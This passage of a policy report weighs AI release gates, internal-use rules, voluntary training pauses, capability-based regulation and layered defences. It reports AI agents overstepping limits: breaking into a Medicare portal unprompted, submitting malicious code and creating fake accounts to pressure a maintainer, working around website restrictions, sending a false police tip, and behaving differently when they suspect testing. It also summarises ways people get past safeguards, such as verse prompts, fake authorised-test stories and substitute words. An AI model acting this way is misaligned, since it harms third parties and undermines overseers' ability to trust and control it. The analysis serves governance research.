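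Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, makes his fullest argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He writes that no single step created a licence, but that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He sees the treatment of Anthropic as an implicit threat to any developer that refuses. Others reached the same conclusion before Conner, and people with different politics share it. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had called the order a de facto involuntary approval system by June 26. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) concluded from GPT-5.6 that the government had adopted a policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic.

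The administration's best reply is that the order's text disclaims any licensing power, that OpenAI agreed to the request, and that a company can legally refuse. This seems right as a matter of law. But after June 12 a developer had reason to think it could lose its main product if it refused, and a condition that a company dares not refuse works much like a licence. Two cases in one month are not many to generalise from, though, and without the framework outsiders cannot tell how the government treats a developer that declines.

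Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to hold a model back, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Without these safeguards, he argues, a president could abuse the power. His hypothetical examples are secretly giving early access to one political party while denying it to the other, and blocking a company while approving a competitor in which the president's family had invested.

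The secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the arrangement reduces risk. Officials may have found a serious fault in GPT-5.6 during those 12 days and had it fixed, or they may have found nothing, so b in the formula could be anywhere from zero to something substantial. A published summary of each review, with dangerous details removed, would let outsiders narrow that range. Stratfor also warns that limits on American releases could help Chinese developers sell competing models. A 12-day delay seems unlikely to lose American developers many customers, but regularly using the full 30 days, or extending them without notice, might.

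### Harm without a release

A release gate does not cover what a developer does with its own models. OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal without any customer asking it to. Two reports published in October 2026 describe similar behaviour by Anthropic's models.

In the first incident, during an AISI test in July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI had given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. AISI reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm had resulted.

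Anthropic had already released Mythos 5 to selected partners in June, so it was too late for a check before that release. AISI's follow-up experiments suggest that the tests used in such a check could be unreliable. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real and unrelated person, it attacked just as often. Asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful, so it could have passed a test that only asked about its values. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much their behaviour had improved.

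*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on October 9, describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites, including some that belong to US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. Haiku 4.5, which sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, had been on general release since October 2025. All the cases arose in Anthropic's evaluations and internal use, so a rule that takes effect at release would not have prevented them, whether or not the model was public.

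Anthropic responded to the summer's incidents by changing how it trained models as well as how it released them. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, one involving Mythos 5. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reported that it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job.

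In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, argues more generally that safeguards must address risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases (Toh, 2026). A gate on releases may even make the problem of risky internal use worse. While the public waits for a model, its developer can keep using it to write code, run agents and build the next model, which widens the gap between what the company has and what outsiders have seen. Defenders then get less warning, which works against the purpose of a buffer.

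Existing law reaches internal use only lightly:

- The EU's AI Act mostly covers it, though the details remain unsettled.
- California's SB 53 makes large developers explain in their published frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments, normally every three months. The state cannot use the law to stop the use.
- New York's RAISE Act copies much of this.
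- Laws against computer crime apply whether or not a model is public, but they usually depend on a person's intent, which fits badly when an agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to enter.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes going much further. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators who work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. Companies would have to do the assessments each time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block internal training and use as well as commercial releases, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. This would add a check at the point where the October incidents began. Most of those incidents, however, involved familiar work such as evaluations, so the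 assessments would have to cover what agents could reach during tests as well as what the model could do.

### Restraint by a single developer

Amodei's essay of November 30, 2026 also announced steps that Anthropic was taking on its own. Early news coverage tended to conflate them. For example, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) treated the six-week delay as applying to a model's public release, when it applied to training a model that did not yet exist.

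| Measure | What it delays | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Starting to pretrain the next model in January instead of November | A future model | Smaller-scale research, and work on existing models |
| Pausing general release of new frontier models until misuse classifiers improve | Public access | Internal use |
| Limiting internal use of one frontier model during further testing | Most staff's use of that model | Work with other models |
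| Waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, as an experiment | Use of the model to build its successors | The same research with older models |

In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei's reasons for delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Anthropic wanted to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

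Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a forecast from the AI Futures Project, a research group that models the pace of AI development. In the group's model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland suspects this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, and pretraining is only one of the things that make models more capable.

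The 14-day wait looks more promising, because it would apply again with every new model. If Anthropic kept to it while AI comes to automate AI research, Lifland expects full automation of that research about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than any human, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is modest because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

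All of these figures come from one model of a process that has not happened yet, and Lifland says the uncertainty is wide. The AI Futures Project also wants a halt to AI research and development as soon as possible, so it has a reason to find small measures inadequate. But a simpler argument supports its view of the training delay. If only one company slows down, it can delay the first dangerous model by no more than its lead over the next company. If Anthropic leads a rival by three weeks, a six-week delay postpones the danger by three weeks at most.

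Anthropic's defenders can reply that postponing dangerous capabilities was never the main aim. Better security makes the weights harder to steal, and a stolen model would end any adaptation buffer at once. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models. If that work halves the chance of a theft, it could be worth far more than two or three days, though nobody outside the company can yet tell whether it will.

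Amodei's other defence is that Anthropic sets an example, which he calls a "race to the top". When a job candidate chooses Anthropic over a responsible practice, he asks the candidate to tell the companies that lost out. He writes that these rivals then usually become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is an interested party, but there is some evidence of convergence. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, responded favourably to Amodei's first essay on pacing in September, and OpenAI had also paused some training over the summer. However, OpenAI disclosed its pause before Anthropic did, and both companies were reacting to trouble with their own agents, which may explain the convergence as well as Anthropic's example does.

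Critics doubt both the example and the company setting it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's own race towards superintelligence also encourages rivals to race, and that the standards it wants them to copy are still woefully inadequate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when it called for a slower one. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the November announcement. The rise suggests that investors did not expect the delay to cost the company much, though many things move share prices.

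Voluntary restraint is also easy to reverse. According to The Next Web, Anthropic pledged in 2023 never to train a model without adequate safety measures already in place, then dropped that pledge in February 2026 in favour of matching its competitors' efforts. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Outsiders may also be unable to tell when a company is holding back. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside Anthropic and might be able to answer that, if their agreements let them publish what they see.

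A law could make all the leading American developers wait together, so that none would fall behind the others. It would not bind Chinese developers, and Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them. A lead of 6 to 12 months would leave room for a wait of 60 to 90 days, but a much shorter one might not, and neither would allow a delay of many years. Amodei thinks the risks can become very small if companies and governments make the right choices. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slower development, and therefore probably an agreement with China.

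## Attaching rules to what deployed systems can do

A check at release cannot cover abilities that appear only after people start using a model, or systems that a developer never releases. Some writers would therefore attach rules to deployed capabilities instead. At least three proposals would do this, and each would prevent a different kind of displacement of risk.

### Three proposals under one name

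A government could require someone to assess each system in use, including the model and everything around it, and to reassess it whenever a part changed. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes a method, developed partly at the Singapore government's technology agency, for doing this with AI agents. An organisation lists what an agent can do without human help, such as running code, making payments or publishing official statements, and applies controls to each ability. The method classifies abilities instead of tools because many search tools do the same job, while a single connection to a code-sharing site can allow many different actions.

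A government could also apply one rule to every model with a given ability, whoever made it. For example, it might require any company to screen requests for cyberattacks if it hosts a model that can complete AISI's 32-step attack. In June 2026 such a rule would have covered GPT-5.5 as well as Anthropic's models, so attackers could not have avoided it by switching between them.

Other proposals regulate harmful uses rather than models, for instance by making it a crime to create intimate images of someone without consent. Still others make potential targets harder to harm, for instance by having banks hold unusually large transfers for a day.

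| Proposal | Displacement it would prevent | Displacement it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Reassess each system in use | From a tested model to a stronger system built on it | To systems nobody assesses, such as a downloaded model with home-made tools |
| One rule for every model with a given ability | From one company's hosted model to a rival's | To open weights already published, or to models just below the line |
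| Regulate uses or protect targets | From one model to another, or to ordinary software | To weaker targets, or to uses the rule doesn't mention |

After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell but kidnappings rose. Likewise, attackers gain nothing by switching AI models when a target is well defended, but they can still look for one that isn't.

One problem with a rule that covers every model with a given ability is that a regulator has to find out which models have it, and the answer depends partly on what people build around the models.

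### Gains that do not come from the model

Most current rules assume that a model's abilities depend mainly on the computing power and data used to train it. While that was true, according to Caputo (2025), regulators could track the resources companies used for training, roughly predict how capable the next model would be, and keep the burden on a few large firms. Goemans and colleagues argue that this approach works less well as more of the progress comes from non-model gains, of which they describe three kinds.

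Inference gain comes from using more computing power while a model works on a request. The model may reason for longer or make many attempts in parallel. OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models made the technique prominent in late 2024. In one of the paper's examples, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini by using recursive self-aggregation, in which a model combines many of its own draft answers. In another, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

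Repeated attempts could almost eliminate a better model's advantage. In AISI's simulated attack, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 30% of attempts and the newer Mythos Preview in 60%. If each attempt succeeds independently at those rates, ten attempts would give an attacker a 97% chance of at least one success with GPT-5.5 and a more than 99.9% chance with Mythos Preview. The advantage would shrink less on a real network, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders. But an attacker can search a copy of a program for flaws as often as the budget allows without anyone noticing the failures.

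Systems gain comes from what people add to a finished model, such as tools, elaborate instructions, or software that makes several agents work together. Google's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to discover a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's makers. Other groups, some with few resources, have since built systems that look for flaws automatically. The state-backed group that misused Claude Code in 2025 also built a complex system around it. These additions cost little compared with training a model, and anyone can copy a design once it is published.

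Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer doesn't have, such as classified data on pathogens, a government's list of undisclosed software flaws, or specialised military hardware. Very few actors own such assets. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have, so the gain could be large, but testers without the assets can't measure it.

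Putting models into robots and letting them keep learning while in use may bring further gains later. A model that keeps learning could lose some of its safety training after passing every test. Many systems together may also produce effects that no single one has. For example, agents trading in the same financial market could set off a chain of failures.

All of this makes tests before release less reliable, because a developer would have to guess how much computing power users will apply, what software they will add and what private data they hold. Goemans and colleagues suggest testing what an actor with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, rather than the model's absolute limit. They also want developers to retest deployed models when new techniques appear, and to forecast gains that nobody has yet achieved. Forecasting looks most promising for inference gain, where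 performance has begun to follow regular patterns as computing power increases.

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge a serious objection, which is that the base model still limits what additions can achieve. Most of the impressive demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used a model at or near the frontier. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign was able to build its own complex system but still chose one of the best hosted models to run it. Goemans and colleagues reply that as widely available models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level with additions, even if the best results still need the best model. They want model-level rules to be "complemented rather than replaced".

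### Duties for builders, agents and cloud companies

Goemans and colleagues propose four kinds of rules that apply beyond the model itself. They also want society to become better at withstanding harm that none of these rules prevents.

| Kind of rule | Who would have the duty | What it might require | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Builders whose additions make a model much more capable | Tests and safeguards like those of model developers | Finding those builders among a very large number |
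| Entity | Companies that develop or deploy advanced AI | Internal reporting channels, safety committees, registration or authorisation | Open weights, box-ticking, and an advantage for established firms |
| Agent | Companies that build or run agents | Limits on access, an identity for each agent, standards for contact between agents | Testing how groups of agents behave |
| Cloud | Companies that rent out computing power or host models | Customer checks and automatic monitoring for misuse | Privacy, law and cost |

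Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, and a model developer may gain from rules that share its duties with others. But Google also builds AI systems and sells cloud services, so it would take on most of the new duties too.

Rules on companies that build on models could prevent a kind of displacement that a release gate would not, in which an attacker switches from the tested product to a third party's stronger version of it. But far more companies build on models than train them, and Khoo and colleagues say that giving every agent a detailed, customised assessment is unsustainable in the long run. Goemans and colleagues would exempt ordinary products such as language-learning apps and cover only systems that add substantially to what the model can do. Someone would still have to test a system to find out whether it adds that much.

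A badly drafted duty can also cover almost everyone. HB 1709, a bill Texas legislators considered in 2025, would have required companies to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI used in decisions about services and jobs. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, read the bill as covering even a small business that advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm would choose who saw the advertisement.

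The EU's AI Act places some duties on companies that deploy high-risk systems and requires monitoring after sale. Terren's *Beyond Safe Models* (2025) finds this monitoring too narrow, because providers do most of it and concentrate on technical compliance and serious incidents. The Act may also put a multinational with its own lawyers and auditors in the same risk class as a small recruitment firm using an off-the-shelf tool, though the small firm is much less able to notice a problem. CERRE (2025), a European research centre on regulation, says that the Act hardly considers cloud and model platforms, which could be crucial for monitoring risk.

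A cloud company could watch for signs of misuse that no single application would reveal. For example, an automatic classifier might flag a customer's requests about pathogens just as the customer's use of computing power jumps. Goemans and colleagues think the two signals together might justify inspecting selected logs, unless the customer is a verified user with a legitimate reason.

The threat to privacy is considerable because hospitals and law firms put confidential records on rented machines. Critics have already called identity checks incompatible with some privacy rules. A company that rents out bare hardware would usually need new technical methods to see what its customers run, and it's unclear whether misuse would require enough computing power to stand out from ordinary work.

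### Defending the point of attack

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, go further than Goemans and colleagues. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to click, while the harmful content is on the linked website, which the model is not shown. To reliably avoid writing phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails.

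Most of the questions a bioterrorist would need to ask are about ordinary biology, and a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and then present them misleadingly. Refusing every request that could help an attacker would make a model useless to almost everyone else.

Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences placed where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous websites catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. Tests before release would give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. Outsiders would run these tests, because a developer has little reason to look for a danger it can't fix.

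Narayanan and Kapoor accept that models themselves should refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They also think a model's host can detect misuse afterwards much more easily than block it in advance, because an investigator can look at hundreds of requests from one account instead of judging each by itself. They would therefore require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, says that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings. Since Narayanan and Kapoor already allow exceptions, the two sides disagree mostly about how many measures belong in each place.

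Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Rescorla is concerned with skilled users who can defeat a model's safeguards even when it detects misuse, rather than with misuse the model cannot detect, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's concern. Safeguards on hosted models are modestly effective, though researchers have got past them by methods as simple as putting a request into verse. With open weights, users can remove the safeguards altogether, with little loss of the model's ability.

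Rescorla concludes that governments should concentrate on limiting the effects of misuse. They could help secure the software in hospitals and power systems, fund work on neglected open-source projects, and control the materials needed for chemical and biological weapons. The argument is strong for well-funded attackers. Rescorla says safeguards on hosted models may at best force them to use open models, supply their own computing power and accept slightly worse results. But those requirements would stop some less capable people, so the safeguards still have some value.

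Defences at the target also place much of the burden on people who did nothing to create the danger. If anyone can fake a convincing video, everyone has to become warier of real ones. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that such defences "impose a great cost on the rest of society" and that the law has no good way to charge developers for their share. A policy that relies on targets to protect themselves therefore prevents one kind of displacement but shifts much of the burden from developers to everyone else.

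Some attacks would also be over before anyone could respond. The transfers in the Binance theft took about four minutes. Banks can sometimes recover stolen money, but nobody can recall a released pathogen. Finding the responsible account a week later helps prevent a second attack, which is useful against fraud but doesn't help when the first attack is catastrophic. A release gate has an advantage against harms of that kind because it can work before anyone has the ability to cause them.

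### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan think that rules based on models and rules based on uses both have the wrong trigger. Training compute has proved a poor guide to a model's ability. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, almost certainly used fewer than the 10^26 operations set as the threshold in a vetoed California bill, yet it outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics. Counting the operations is also hard, because lawmakers have to decide whether to include failed training runs or the computing used to generate training data.

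A law could apply directly to models with a dangerous ability instead of using a proxy. But if discovering the ability brings new duties, developers have a reason not to look for it. Any rule that covers every model with a given ability has this problem unless outsiders do the testing.

Rules at the point of use have a different weakness. If a model has learned during training to deceive people, its users can rarely detect this and may be the ones it deceives.

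Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier. A spending threshold could also cover a well-funded start-up with few customers, such as SSI, that a revenue threshold would miss.

They compare AI companies with banks. A regulator can judge a medicine as a product because its risk seldom changes after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. Similarly, some risks in an AI company do not come from the properties of any one model:

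- A spy steals a training method that would let another country build powerful models.
- A disloyal employee sabotages the company's safety systems.
- Hundreds of small models work together, each below the threshold for regulation.
- A capable agent that knows nothing dangerous about biology works with a weaker model that does.

Under this proposal, a company might report regularly on any major new ability or dangerous tendency it had found in the systems it was training, storing or using. Between those reports, it would also disclose any decision likely to increase risk substantially. Nobody would need to decide what counts as a new model or a release. A rule like this would stop risk from moving between parts of the same company, for example from public products to internal use. It would have covered the agent that broke into the Medicare portal wherever OpenAI was running it.

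Such a rule does much less to reduce risk outside the largest companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan are not very worried that developers will split into smaller firms to avoid it, since courts and regulators have dealt with this tactic in other industries and would easily recognise it among so few companies. They are more worried that models well behind the frontier could become dangerous and spread. They admit they have no very good answer beyond a huge investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

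According to Lawfare, officials in the US executive branch are now considering a related approach, in which an industry body (a self-regulatory organisation) would set rules that legally bind all frontier developers. Developers could appeal the body's decisions to its supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would control the body or that the rules would be stifling.

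### When helpful and harmful abilities are the same

A rule aimed at one ability may also remove something valuable. Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, points out that the same general knowledge and skill at explaining make a model a good tutor for a child and a good instructor for a criminal. Rules borrowed from product safety tend to be written to reduce the harm without weighing the benefit, because each group of campaigners sees only its own part of the problem. People worried about fraud ask for one restriction, people worried about pathogens ask for another, and few lobby to keep the benefits that are lost as a result.

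Leicht would regulate what goes into AI, including the companies, data and computing power, and accept some scams and other preventable harms. Leicht also favors this approach because product rules usually do not cover a model that its developer uses only internally. But accepting preventable harms is easier for people who gain from the technology than for scam victims.

The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 made the model much worse at debugging, which resembles an attack, but hardly changed its office work. A narrow rule should work best where the harmful result is easy to recognise and few people have a good reason to want it.

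### The measures against image editing in Grok

Sexualised edits of photographs come close to that description. A model has no way to check whether the person in a picture has consented, so it can refuse to make abusive images only by refusing intimate images of real people in general. Narayanan and Kapoor think this broad refusal is worthwhile, but that refusing to write emails is not.

In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, introduced image editing in Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Users could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to undress the person, and the result would appear in the same public conversation. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that researchers had found Grok was producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Some of the images showed children.

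X's first restriction, on January 9, 2026, limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers, but TechSpot noted that anyone could still use the separate Grok app for free. The app did not post its images publicly, so any misuse that moved there would be harder to see.

On January 14, X announced that it had taken technical measures to stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the rule applied to every user, including subscribers, but that several reports suggested it was not yet working. X also said it would block the generation of such images wherever they were illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. TechSpot reported that The Verge found free accounts could still undress images of real women in the United Kingdom, where generating such images was illegal.

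The measures therefore restricted one deployed capability and left Grok's other functions unchanged. X carried them out under pressure from governments that were threatening penalties or had opened investigations.

The best evidence on what happened next comes from Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*. Between February 19 and March 27, they collected about two million public conversations with Grok and examined roughly 50,000 in which Grok produced an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as likely abuse, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, about 3% of the conversations examined. In 57 of the confirmed cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture and may have consented.

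So the restriction was still letting through some images it was meant to block more than a month after X announced it. It is harder to say how much it had achieved, because the study has no comparable sample from before January. Its 3% is a share of public conversations that produced images, so it cannot be compared with an estimate of thousands of images an hour. The study also could not include images made privately or already removed.

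The requests suggest how users got round the restriction. About 60% asked for more revealing clothing, and 54% asked for a sexualised outfit, such as a bunny suit. Only about 5% specifically asked for swimwear. Users may have switched away from bikinis, which X had named, or they may never have been very interested in them. Fontana and colleagues also cite an audit of 43 earlier incidents, which found people using substitute words to get past safeguards. They recommend judging the whole conversation, including the images, because a filter for particular garments or words would miss many such requests.

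The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and the nine most active accounted for about a fifth. X could have found their accounts by looking at users' past requests, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Suspending them might have noticeably reduced the number of cases, although the users could have opened new accounts.

Nobody appears to have measured whether people left Grok for other tools. The closest evidence concerns two earlier events. On April 28, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which criminalised publishing intimate images, including fakes, without consent. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such images, shut down after a supplier withdrew its service. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) looked at what happened on three other sites.

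The study compared the sections of each site that carried fake or AI-generated images with a mix of that site's other pornographic sections, weighted to match earlier trends. The mix provided an estimate of what would have happened without the law and the shutdown.

| Site and section | Change in weekly posts relative to the estimate |
|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and AI images | 737 more |
| Website B, AI-generated images | 103 more |
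| Website B, fakes | No significant change |
| Website B, celebrities | No significant change |
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 more |

New contributors also increased in the two AI sections where the researchers could count them. On 4chan, about 86% of a sample of opening posts asked for fake sexual images, and most of the people depicted seemed to be private individuals. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the activity moved and grew.

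Their results are worrying, but they do not show how many users of the closed site moved, because the researchers counted posts and contributors on each site without tracking individuals between sites. Activity on Website A had begun to rise in March, before either event, perhaps because people expected the new law or because British rules were taking effect. AI image tools were also spreading quickly, which could have made AI images grow faster than other pornography even if MrDeepfakes had stayed open. The researchers also found no evidence that the three sites were taking images down, so the study is of little use for predicting what active enforcement would do.

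Grok's users may respond differently. On X, they could get such an image by typing a single reply, while elsewhere they had to find a tool, upload a photograph, generate the picture and then post it. Many might not bother, and for this reason Rescorla expects restrictions on mainstream platforms to reduce the volume of images, with some users turning to specialised sites. The committed minority, including the people who made repeated requests, seem much more likely to move to those sites.

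The harm depends on where users move. Grok posted its images in public conversations, often under the target's own photograph. An image made with a private app and never shared probably does less harm, so e could be well below 1 even if most users switched. But sharing was the purpose of the sites that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied, and many people making requests on 4chan described the target as a classmate, colleague or girlfriend.

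## Combining instruments

Rules on releases and rules on deployed capabilities each leave some routes to harm open. A regulator may therefore reduce risk more by adopting two modest rules that cover different routes than by perfecting one.

### Defence in depth

Bengio and colleagues describe defence in depth as several independent, overlapping layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can still prevent harm. They compare it with infectious disease control, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing all fail sometimes but together prevent many infections. Some layers are separate from the model, such as controls on the materials someone would need for a biological attack. Bengio and colleagues think the approach works mainly against accidents, malfunctions and misuse, and may do less about systemic risks such as widespread job losses.

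Combining instruments works well only if they fail for different reasons and together cover every main route to harm. The invented numbers below show how much the result depends on these conditions. One instrument stops 80% of the harm that reaches it, and the other stops 70%.

| Situation | Calculation | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The layers fail independently | 0.2 × 0.3 | 6% |
| The second layer fails on every case the first one misses | 0.2 × 1 | 20% |
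| The layers are independent, but 30% of harm takes a route neither covers | 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.06) | About 34% |
| As above, and half of the blocked harm moves to the uncovered route | 0.342 + (0.5 × 0.658) | About 67% |

In the third case, raising the second layer's effectiveness from 70% to 90% would reduce the remaining harm only from 34% to 31%. A new rule that stopped half of the harm on the uncovered route would reduce it from 34% to 19%.

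Safeguards on a single model are seldom independent. A company may train the model to refuse dangerous requests, screen requests with one classifier and screen answers with another, but a convincing story about an authorised security test could fool all three. Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has a 6% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 46% chance of succeeding at least once. Suspending accounts after a few blocked attempts may therefore add more protection than another filter of the same kind.

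### Choosing a second instrument

For each route on the list, a regulator can use the displacement formula to estimate how much harm would remain after the first rule, including harm that has moved there. The second rule should act on the route with the largest share of the remaining harm and make switching to another route difficult.

In this invented example, total harm starts at 100 points. The first rule covers hosted models, and the last two columns each add a different second rule.

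| Route | No rule | Rule on hosted models | Add customer checks on rented computers | Add faster patching instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted models | 50 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Open weights | 30 | 48 | 24 | 32 |
| Ordinary tools | 20 | 30 | 42 | 20 |
| **Total** | **100** | **84** | **72** | **56** |

The first rule blocks 44 points of harm, but 28 of them return through the other two routes. Another safeguard on hosted models could remove at most 6 more points, whereas open weights now account for 48. Customer checks stop 24 of those 48 points, but 12 of the 24 move to ordinary tools.

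Faster patching prevents more harm overall here, although it prevents less of the harm from open weights. It cuts the harm from every route by a third, because attackers cannot exploit a repaired flaw, whatever tool they use. That estimate has to account for attackers who switch to organisations that patch slowly. The regulator should also subtract any harm the second rule causes by hindering defenders.

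### Cyber misuse: restricted access and faster patching

Restricting access to a model gives defenders time to patch software. The two measures mostly fail for different reasons. A restriction stops working when a rival releases a similar model, while patching falls behind when maintainers are short of time or users don't install updates.

Suppose defenders need 240 days to find a set of flaws, repair them and deliver the repairs. If attackers have an equally good model from the start, they have up to 240 days to use the flaws. A restriction that delays attackers' access to such a model by 180 days cuts that to 60. If extra staff also shorten the defenders' work to 170 days, the repairs are delivered ten days before attackers get the model.

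Project Glasswing provided the delay, but repairs still fell behind. One alternative is to remove whole classes of flaws instead of patching them one at a time. Bengio and colleagues point to TRACTOR, a US defence research project that aims to translate software from C into Rust, a programming language that prevents many errors in how programs handle memory. They also say it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI tools for finding flaws.

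Britain is using both spending and legislation to strengthen its defences. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists another £500 million for testing advanced AI, building AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. A Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres and managed IT providers, and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours.

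None of this yet shows that organisations repair flaws faster. The bill may also leave a gap, because the government has promised only to review whether its own services should come under the rules. In late November 2026, attackers hit the Department for Work and Pensions. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that they had used AI, though investigators had not finished their work.

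### Biological misuse: model safeguards and DNA screening

Someone who gets biological instructions from an AI model still needs physical material. Laboratories often order custom DNA from specialist companies or print it themselves on a benchtop synthesizer. Screening means checking each order for sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and verifying who the customer is. It can stop an order whether the plan came from a hosted model, an open model or a textbook.

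The United States has tied screening to research money since 2024. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that a May 2025 executive order told agencies to revise or replace that framework. The replacement came on November 5, 2026, and takes full effect in October 2027. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, it has these main requirements:

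- Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must verify customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA. They must use a screening system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
- Suppliers must report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
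- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

A researcher who commits a violation can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. The violation can also count against their whole institution.

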